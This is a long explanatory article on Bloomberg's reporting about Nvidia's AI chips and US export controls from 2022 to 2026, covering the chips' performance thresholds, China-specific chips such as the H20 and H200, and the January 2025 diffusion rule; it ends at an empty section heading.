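# Bloomberg's reporting on Nvidia, AI chips and US export controls

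## The reporters, the company and the rules

Bloomberg News is the news arm of Bloomberg L.P., a New York company that earns most of its money by selling financial data to banks, funds and traders. From 2022 to 2025 its reporters covered Nvidia, the California company whose processors do most of the world's AI computing, and the growing set of US export controls on those processors. These controls forbid sending listed products to certain places or users without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, and from August 2022 it used them to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

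### The reporters and their clients

Ian King covers chip companies. Fortune's *Ian King* page collects his Bloomberg stories that the magazine republishes, including reports on Nvidia up to August 2026. That month, he, Silla Brush and Todd Gillespie wrote about Nvidia turning to Wall Street for a $500 billion funding commitment.

Mackenzie Hawkins joined Bloomberg in 2022 and wrote about municipal bonds, then about economic policy in Washington. She moved to semiconductors and industrial policy in March 2024, according to *Hawkins to cover semiconductors for Bloomberg* (Roush, 2024), after BIS had issued its two main rules on AI chips. Jenny Leonard had covered trade for Bloomberg since May 2018 and joined its White House team in January 2021, according to *Bloomberg's Leonard moving to White House team* (Roush, 2021). She left Washington for Germany in April 2025, according to Bruegel's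 *Jenny Leonard*, but kept covering chips for a while. Fortune carries a story of 13 May 2025 by Hawkins, Leonard and Ben Bartenstein on a US plan to let the United Arab Emirates buy more than a million Nvidia chips.

Colleagues in Asia contributed reporting to many stories. Debby Wu and Vlad Savov shared bylines with King on Nvidia's products and delays, and Gao Yuan and Heesu Lee shared them with Hawkins on chip shipments.

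Most of this work goes first to subscribers of the Bloomberg terminal, a service that puts prices, news and messages on one screen and costs each user well over $20,000 a year. Many of them trade on what they read, so Bloomberg publishes a headline within moments of a company's filing and expands the story over the next few hours. Newspapers and magazines that buy Bloomberg's copy get it later. News agencies compete on speed when the news is a public document, because they all have the same text. If the news is an unpublished government plan, they compete to get the story at all, and for that a reporter needs officials who will talk.

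Officials rarely speak on the record about unfinished policy, so reporters cite "people familiar with the matter", meaning sources whom they know but do not name. Prowly's *Mackenzie Hawkins*, an entry in a media database, includes the opening of one such story, about early discussions among US officials on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The phrase could mean the person who drafted the rule or a lobbyist who heard about the draft, and readers cannot tell which. Sources also have their own motives, and an official may leak a plan to build support for it or to stop it.

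Nvidia sometimes publicly disagrees with the reporting. According to the summary in NDTV's *Ian King Bloomberg*, a September 2024 story by King and Leah Nylen included both Nvidia's statement that the Justice Department had not subpoenaed it in an antitrust inquiry and a description of a request the department had sent, from a person "with direct knowledge of the matter". Only a later public document can settle a conflict like that, and often none appears.

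### From $400 million at risk to $115.8 billion a quarter

Nvidia itself made the new export controls public on the evening of 31 August 2022. It disclosed in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that the government now required a licence for sales to China and Russia of its A100 and forthcoming H100, the processors that data centres buy to train AI models. Axios' *U.S. restricts chip sales to China* (2022) quoted the reason given in the filing, a risk that the products would end up in a "military end use". Converge Digest reported that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter had included about $400 million of sales to China that might now need a licence. That was close to 7% of the total forecast of about $5.9 billion.

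All the outlets were working from the same filing, so none had a scoop. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Declines on Warning That China Restriction May Hurt Sales* (2022) reported that the shares fell as much as 5.1% in late trading. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Tumbles After New US Rule Threatens Chip Exports to China* (2022) reported that the drop had reached 12% by the next day. An important difference between the accounts is that Fortune (2022) described Chinese customers as barred from buying the chips, while Bloomberg's first report said sales would need US approval, which is closer to the filing. A licence requirement amounts to a ban if the government refuses every application, but outsiders could not yet know whether it would.

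A year later, demand had recovered and Nvidia was short of chips. The success of ChatGPT had set off a rush for H100s, and in August 2023 Nvidia forecast revenue of about $16 billion for the next quarter, when analysts had expected about $12.5 billion. King's headline, still on Fortune's *Ian King* page, called it a "blowout forecast". Nvidia designs its chips and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The bottleneck was mostly a packaging step that joins the processor to fast memory. In September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' demand for this step and that the shortage might last eighteen months.

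When BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, Nvidia told investors to expect no meaningful effect in the near term, because that shortage meant chips it could not sell to China had buyers elsewhere. Fortune (2023) gave the company's market value at the time as about $1 trillion. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, found that Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster.

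Nvidia has since grown so much that $400 million is less than 1% of its quarterly revenue. In November 2025, after the company reported quarterly revenue of $57.0 billion, King reported that it forecast about $65 billion for the January quarter, against the $62 billion analysts expected, according to The Japan Times' *Ian King*. A year later, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The total was nearly twenty times its revenue in the quarter of the 2022 warning. Wraight (2026) noted in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that the company's $130 billion forecast for the following quarter excludes China. Colette Kress, the finance chief, presented the results as interim chief executive. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had led it throughout the period of the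 controls, had resigned five days earlier, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

These numbers don't prove that the controls cost Nvidia nothing. With free access to China, the company might have earned much more, or it might only have sold the same chips to different customers while TSMC was short of capacity.

### How the rules define a restricted chip

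BIS works from a list of controlled products, each with a classification number, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips. An exporter checks whether the number, the destination and the buyer together require a licence. If they do, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before it decides. For AI chips bound for China, the October 2022 rule set a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse a licence by default.

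TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods shipped from the US would miss many of them. BIS covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American tools or know-how.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. It did so with Nvidia in August 2022, so the public first learned of the control from a corporate filing. According to Converge Digest, the requirement covered the A100, the H100, any system containing either chip, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips.

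The general rule followed on 7 October 2022 and turned that description into numbers. It restricted a chip that met two conditions together:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more;
- its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it was working on, came to 4,800 or more.

The A100 only just meets both conditions for restriction. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could slow the links, leave the computing speed unchanged and keep selling the chip, as it did with the A800.

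In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and defined two new quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed, adjusted for number format:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers in bits. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest value calculated for any of them.

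Performance density divides this by the area of silicon:

$$\text{Performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}$$

The applicable area takes in only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers adopted at around the 16-nanometre generation.

The data-centre version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The 8-bit format gives the same TPP because it doubles the speed and halves the bit length. The figures on Nvidia's data sheet are twice as large because they assume that the chip can skip over zeros in the data, a shortcut BIS does not count. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is about 19.4.

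The October 2023 rule compares these two numbers with the following thresholds:

| Category | Conditions | Data-centre chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may then demand a licence |

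An H100 has more than three times the performance allowed by each of the top limits. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

Without the density test, a company could easily evade the rule by splitting one large processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and letting the customer wire them together. Dividing by area catches these small, dense chips. To get under the density limit, a designer has to use more silicon for each unit of speed, which makes a big cluster more expensive to build. Neither formula measures memory, a gap Nvidia would use with the H20.

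Officials inside the government disagreed about where to draw the line. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them unnamed. It reported that the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but that the White House and the other three agencies overruled the department. The same revision extended the controls to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China.

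### Compute governance

The people who pushed for these rules believed in compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips have to be made, shipped and installed, and very few companies can make good ones. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, put Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip in question, at over 80%. Chris McGuire, who led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, told The Wire China that his colleagues had come to see a "chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain". The commission recommended controls in 2021. By then, McGuire and several like-minded analysts from a Georgetown University think tank had joined the Biden administration, where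 they helped turn the idea into rules.

The theory depends heavily on facts that are hard to get. A licence describes where a chip is supposed to go, but not whether it arrived and stayed there. Diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that the terms of its export did not permit, does not show up in Nvidia's accounts. BIS does not publish a register of who holds which chips, yet a cap on the chips in a given country, like the one the diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to set, is of little use without a count of the chips there.

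Knowing where the chips are is not enough by itself either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that officials feared Chinese companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100, through subsidiaries abroad. In November 2026 the administration issued rules against remote access, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over a network, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Advocates of compute governance therefore want to know how many chips there are, where they are and who is using them. Customs data and court records provide a little of this information. Reporters with good sources sometimes provide more, which is why Bloomberg, a financial news agency, came to matter to people with no interest in Nvidia's share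 price.

### A test of influence

Whether such reporting changed policy is harder to establish than whether it was right. The best evidence is a citation of the story in a bill, the preamble to a rule or a letter from a congressional committee. Anyone can check a citation, but it proves only that the drafters used the story, and they might have done the same thing without it. An official may also name a story as a reason for acting. This bears directly on motive, but officials choose which of their reasons to give. Without either, the only evidence is that the government acted after the story appeared.

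The fact that a news story ran before a policy change is weak evidence that the story influenced the change, and for Bloomberg's reports on unpublished rules it is close to worthless. If a reporter learns that BIS is drafting a rule and BIS then issues it, the story came first only because the reporter's sources already knew about the plan. A leak can still alter a draft by alarming a company or an ally in time for it to object, but showing this requires evidence of what the draft contained before and after the leak.

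The case for influence is stronger with investigations, because they can give officials new information. The Wire China notes that BIS issued a rule increasing the scrutiny of chip factories after news broke in October 2024 that TSMC might have inadvertently made chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US sanctions. A causal link is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it, and BIS had its own means of learning what TSMC had made. Showing influence would require a citation of the reports in the rule, or an official's statement that they prompted it.

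## Chips designed to fit the rules, from the A800 to the H200

BIS set a limit in October 2022, Nvidia designed chips just below it, and a year later BIS tightened the limit to cover them. Nvidia then designed another chip to fit the new limit, and in April 2025 the government stopped that one too. But President Donald Trump allowed the chip again within three months, and by December he had approved one that Nvidia had never slowed down for China.

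### The A800 and the H800

Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) revealed the A800, the first China-specific chip, a version of an Nvidia product altered to stay below the US limits. Reuters found the A800 on the websites of at least two Chinese server makers and took the specifications from a distributor's page. The chip exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600 on the A100. Nvidia confirmed that the chip existed and said that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Bloomberg had no part in this reporting. The evidence was unusually good because anyone could look up the same pages.

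Nvidia also told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Even if that meant its fiscal quarter, which ended in late October, production began at most a few weeks after the general rule. Nvidia could prepare before the rule came out because the private letter of August 2022 had already set out the same two measures.

Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that slower links were a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. The H800 of March 2023 was a version of the H100 with slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek still used it to train its V3 model. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited the V3 research paper in testimony to Congress in April 2025. Training took 2,788,000 chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which works out at about 57 days.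 Allen attributed part of this result to DeepSeek's skill at optimisation, but he rejected the conclusion that top models no longer need large numbers of advanced chips.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links, and both chips exceeded the new limit, the A800 by only 4% and the H800 by a factor of more than three. BIS announced the change publicly, so no outlet had it exclusively. Nvidia's shares closed 4.7% lower that day, according to *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023).

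Fortune (2023) reported that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia in December 2023 against redesigning another chip to fit the rules. If Nvidia did so around a particular export threshold to enable AI work in China, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia had already announced the H20 by then, and the government took sixteen months to control it.

### How the H20 fitted under the thresholds

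The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so its total processing performance (TPP) is

$$2 \times 74 \times 16 = 2{,}368$$

Switching off cores doesn't shrink the die, which still measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9. The October 2023 rule had four ways to catch a data-centre chip:

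| Condition | Why the H20 escapes |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP is less than half the limit |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more | Density is about half the limit |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, with density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP is 32 points too low |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density is 0.3 too low |

The third condition determined the chip's speed. At 150 trillion operations a second, its TPP would have reached 2,400 and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before exporting it, so the company limited the chip to 148 trillion.

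By this measure the H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power. But the formula counts arithmetic and leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Bandwidth matters a great deal for inference, the running of a finished model, because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

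A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4.0 terabytes a second, so it can read all the weights about 57 times a second. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to read them about 48 times. The arithmetic for one token takes either chip less than a thousandth of a second, so the H20's slower processor hardly matters here, and the H20 is faster than the banned H100. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that campaigned against H20 sales, put the H20's lead at inference at 20%, close to the ratio of the two bandwidths. The lead shrinks, and can disappear, when a server answers many users at once, because it then reads the weights once for all of them and spends more of its time on arithmetic.

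In response to each rule, Nvidia reduced what the rule measured and very little else. Once BIS stopped counting link speed, Nvidia also restored the fast links, and the H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second.

### The H20 in Bloomberg's coverage

On 29 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek's success wiped almost $1 trillion off technology shares, Bloomberg published an exclusive by Hawkins and Leonard, *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia’s China sales*. It cited people familiar with the matter who described very early talks about extending the controls to the H20. They also said that Biden's staff had recommended this but his officials had not acted on it. Reuters, in a story carried by Arab News, cited three sources of its own and credited Bloomberg with the first report.

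Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's shares fell as much as 6.9% after its story, while Reuters reported that the shares were already down for the day and "added slightly to losses". Both accounts can be true if 6.9% was the day's largest fall, but in that case Bloomberg overstated its story's effect.

The report was largely right on substance but less accurate on timing. Bloomberg's sources thought a decision was probably a long way off, but it came ten weeks later. Before then, however, the US public radio network NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had shelved controls that were nearly ready, citing two sources. One of them linked the change to Nvidia's promise to invest in American data centres. Michigan Public reproduces the NPR story as *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*.

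On 15 April Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that the H20 now needed a licence. The government had told the company this on 9 April, the day of NPR's story, and added on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Either the White House changed its mind twice in a few days or NPR's sources had outdated information. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, so the government was now restricting chips by quantities that the 2023 formula left out. Nvidia expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

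The first version of Bloomberg's story, Turner and Hawkins's *Nvidia says new limits on China exports to cost US$5.5 billion*, added little to the filing that every news agency had, beyond an estimate from Bloomberg's own analysts that Nvidia might lose $14 billion to $18 billion in revenue that year. A longer version, The Irish Times' *Nvidia warns Trump curbs on China chips to cost $5.5bn* (2025), added an account from a senior Biden official, who asked for anonymity. The official said that staff had drafted rules against the H20 and a planned successor, the B20, and presented them to Raimondo. She decided against them, partly because the department was busy with the diffusion rule, its plan for worldwide limits on AI chips. According to the official, the staff had estimated that the curbs would make it 3% to 6% more expensive to develop an AI model in China and would cost Nvidia about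 $12 billion, or a million chips at $12,000 each.

Bloomberg later corrected this passage. In a notice dated 16 July 2025 on *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025), it attributed the error to its source, saying it had fixed a "cost analysis originally misstated by Biden official" and clarified the potential effect on Nvidia's revenue. The figures had stood for three months. They mattered because they made the controls look like a bad policy that would cost China little and Nvidia a lot, and readers had no way to check an anonymous official's memory of an internal estimate. Bloomberg deserves credit for correcting the error so long afterwards, but the copy in The Irish Times carries the original numbers without a notice, so anyone who works from syndicated copies can easily repeat them.

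By the date of the correction, the ban was already set to end. Nvidia itself announced on 14 July that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Bloomberg got officials to explain the decision on the record. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg TV on 15 July that the H20 ban had been "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with Beijing. A month earlier, he had told Congress that there was no quid pro quo. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for more than forty years to make such controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded".

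In August the administration required that the government receive 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales in China, as the Financial Times first reported. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) pointed to two possible legal obstacles, the Constitution's ban on export taxes and a statute that forbids BIS from charging fees for licences. In December 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia's own general counsel had considered the arrangement illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026).

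Beijing then undid much of the bargain by discouraging purchases of the H20. On 12 August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and Reuters reported much the same from its own sources that day. The authorities later told companies to stop buying it, citing security grounds.

### The H200, a chip nobody had slowed down

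The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, so it is just as far over the 2023 limit. S&P Global (2025) called it twice as powerful as the H20, but the comparison depends on the measure. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and only about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth.

On 21 November, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Floats Idea of Selling Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025) reported early internal talks about the idea, which its sources warned might come to nothing. Reuters' *Nvidia May Get Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips to China* (2025) appeared the same day with its own sources, so any Bloomberg exclusive lasted only hours. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the substance of the story on Bloomberg TV, saying that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced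 Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Cabinet members rarely confirm anonymously sourced stories so quickly.

Albergotti (2025) reported the decision exclusively for Semafor in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, before Trump announced it on 8 December. Approved customers could buy the chip, and the government would take a 25% surcharge. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) later attributed the decision to a belief that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, citing one person familiar with the deliberations. That account fits what Bessent had said in July about the H20, though it is also the explanation the administration would have wanted people to hear.

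In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. On 24 February David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told a public House committee hearing that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another official, Jeffrey Kessler, said the quantity was still very small, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

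Bloomberg's most specific report from this period, *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026), published on 2 March, described a proposed limit for each Chinese company that would also count comparable chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing figures in November that allow a partial check. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips from the two companies, about a quarter of what they had asked for, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Alibaba was approved for 75,000, the same as the reported cap, and Tencent and its subsidiaries for 150,000, twice the cap. BIS may have counted two Tencent companies separately or made an exception. Either way, these round numbers suggest that officials used something like the limit Bloomberg described.

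Shipments became substantial in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November, Kress told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) are both based on that call. Reuters reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later, Bessent said that the existing limits on chips were sufficient, but the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had already described a growing consensus in Congress for tighter ones, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

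### Should the US sell China weaker chips?

IFP made the most detailed case against the H20 in April 2025, just before Nvidia disclosed the ban. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s, about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. The H20 was below the chip thresholds, but a separate US rule forbids supplying chips for a supercomputer in China, defined as a system that provides 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit easily in that space. To stay legal, the buyers would have had to split their order among some 500 separate clusters, which makes no engineering sense.

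IFP's figure is a little too low because it uses the chip's speed in TF32, a shortened number format. At the H20's full 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations a second, the threshold is about 4,500 chips. The order would still fill about 290 clusters, so IFP's argument still holds. Its claim that Tencent had probably broken the rule already is weaker, because its evidence is a set of instructions in a public code repository that cover only fine-tuning, the last stage of training.

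IFP also argued that every H20 used up manufacturing capacity that could have gone to a better chip for an American buyer. The argument is plausible for future production but fails for chips already built. If Nvidia could have turned its stock into something else at little cost, it would not have written off so much of it in the $5.5 billion charge.

Nvidia responds that controls weaken American companies and make China more determined to do without American technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, added that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for research, and that the US market is too small by itself (ITIF, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Bloomberg in July 2025 that H20 sales would take business from Huawei (*Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). On this view, Chinese developers who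 use Nvidia's chips and software will continue to need them, and Huawei will lose the income it needs to catch up.

Much of the disagreement is about how many good chips Huawei can make. Bessent suggested that Huawei already had an equivalent to the H20. IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip at the time had about 60% of the H100's performance at inference, and that the company might have parts for only about a million of these chips, with many of the parts obtained from TSMC through shell companies. Both could be right, because a few Huawei systems might match Nvidia's even if Huawei can't make nearly enough of them to supply China. In that case, American sales would fill a shortage.

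Later events count more against Nvidia's side. Sales can keep China dependent only if China buys, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 when they were available. By December 2025 Sacks himself thought China was choosing its own chips over the H200. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Nvidia could reply that Beijing had learned from three years of changing rules not to rely on an American supplier, and nobody can test what China would have done without the controls. The Congressional Research Service noted, however, that self-reliance was already Chinese policy.

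### Who used the reporting

The clearest example of a policymaker citing news coverage in this episode is Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Lutnick, which referred to an NPR story. She wrote before the H20 ban became public about "reports that the Commerce Department has paused its plan" to restrict the chip, according to the Taipei Times (2025). If she wrote after 9 April, her letter can't have caused the restriction, because the government had already told Nvidia about it. Sacks cited news reports as his grounds for thinking that China was rejecting the H200, so journalism had shaped his view by his own account, but this doesn't show that Bloomberg's reporting had.

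The evidence that Bloomberg's January 2025 exclusive influenced policy is weaker than its timing suggests. Its sources said that the idea dated from the Biden administration, and the leaders of the House committee on China warned the administration about the H20 that same month. Neither the licence requirement nor Nvidia's filing mentions the story. Researchers at IFP did cite it, in a footnote on how DeepSeek had obtained American chips legally.

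IFP's other citation of Bloomberg suggests that early reports of planned controls may help Chinese companies stockpile. In June 2024 Hawkins and King reported that the US was considering more limits on the technology China needs for AI chips. IFP cited their story as evidence that plans to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in these chips, had leaked nearly six months before the rule of December 2024, and argued that the delay let Huawei stockpile a year's supply. Something similar may have happened with the H20. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that a ban was under discussion, and Chinese companies ordered $16 billion worth of the chips in the first three months of that year, partly because they expected a ban. But DeepSeek's popularity was also increasing demand for the H20, and buyers who had already lost access to the A800 and the H800 had reason to expect a ban even without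 Bloomberg's report.

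## Reporting the diffusion rule before it was published

The diffusion rule, which had kept Raimondo's department too busy to restrict the H20, first became public as an idea about the Persian Gulf. On 14 October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Biden administration officials had discussed capping sales of advanced AI chips country by country. Bloomberg almost certainly had the story first, since Reuters credited it in Business Reporter's *US mulls capping Nvidia AI chips exports to some countries*.

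Bloomberg's sources described a ceiling on export licences for certain countries, especially Gulf states with the money to build large AI data centres. According to the full text of *US weighs capping exports of AI chips from Nvidia and AMD* in The Spokesman-Review, the talks were at an early stage, and such a policy might be hard to finish before Biden left office. Officials disagreed about the aim. Some thought a foreign rival to Nvidia was a long way off and wanted to set strict terms while the US had the advantage. Others worried that strict terms would send customers to China once it had good chips to sell.

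The administration finished the rule a week before leaving office. The rule used the mechanism Bloomberg had described but applied it to most of the world. Either the plan expanded between October and January, or Bloomberg's sources knew only the part that concerned the Gulf.

### The January report and the official text

Bloomberg published the plan in detail on the evening of 8 January 2025. Fortune carried a copy, *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025), which readers can check almost line by line against the rule that BIS announced on 13 January.

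| Bloomberg, 8 January | The rule, 13 January |
|---|---|
| The US and 18 allies get chips almost freely | The same |
| China, Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo get none | Presumption of denial for the same group |
| Other countries can each have about 50,000 processors from 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP each, or up to twice that if the government gives Washington assurances |
| Companies with worldwide approval keep at least 75% of their computing power in the US and allied countries, and put no more than 7% in any other country | The same |
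| Controls on the weights of powerful closed models, but not open ones | The same, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Publication as soon as Friday 10 January | Monday 13 January |

Bloomberg reported, citing a single source, that the controls on model weights would not apply to companies with worldwide approval. This was too simple, because the final rule let those companies keep such weights outside the allied countries only in facilities that met set security standards, and never in China.

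The report also left out the 120-day delay before companies had to comply. Fortune's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025) noted on the day of the announcement that this gave the incoming Trump administration time to make changes. The delay mattered more than any of the percentages because it meant that Trump would decide whether the rule ever applied.

### What the rule required

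The rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips (category 3A090.a) to the whole world. It sorted buyers by where the chips would go and where the buyer's parent company had its head office. The full text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

Buyers in the 18 allied countries needed no licence if their parent company was also from one of those countries or the US. The allies were twelve countries in western and northern Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. About 120 other countries, including close partners such as Poland, Israel, Switzerland and Mexico, were subject to caps. BIS would approve licences for each of these countries by default until the country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them.

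Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. Purchases by validated end users, companies that BIS approves in advance if they meet standards on security and human rights, did not count either. Companies from the US and the allied countries could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. Companies from elsewhere needed a separate approval for each country, with its own limit on computing power.

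Validated end users would have had to report their chips to BIS twice a year. Applicants for a single-country approval also had to explain how they would show that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. These requirements may have been the most valuable part of the rule for advocates of compute governance, since BIS lacked a count of chips abroad and would have gained a partial one.

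Under new controls on model weights, a company would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse if the recipient's parent company came from outside the US and the 18 allies. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a closed model was exempt if it was less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

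### The country cap in H100s

The rule states the cap in TPP, which means little to most readers. Divided by the H100's TPP of 15,824, it comes to

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 49{,}900 \text{ chips}$$

This confirms Bloomberg's figure of about 50,000. Other limits in the rule are also round numbers when converted to H100s. The exception for small orders comes to 1,700 H100s a year, and the limit for a validated end user in a single country starts at 40,000 and rises to 320,000 in 2027. Officials almost certainly chose these limits in H100s and then converted them, which would explain how Bloomberg's sources could give a number of processors when there is none in the rule.

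The same cap allows fewer chips if they are faster. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could import only about 22,000 of them.

The cap also allowed more chips than the headline number. It did not count chips that arrived before 2025, and a country with three validated end users could have had 960,000 more H100s by 2027. Small orders were another possible loophole, because thirty unrelated buyers could together import 51,000 H100s without a licence, more than the whole national allocation. The rule counted all the subsidiaries of one parent company as a single buyer, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. But BIS would have relied on buyers to say honestly who owned them.

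Nor would the cap alone have kept a country from training a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. If 50,000 H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the time needed is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{50{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about two months. The cap would have limited how many such models a country could train and how far it could go beyond the threshold. A separate condition barred validated end users from training them outside the US and the allied countries without permission.

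### Nvidia's attack and the withdrawal

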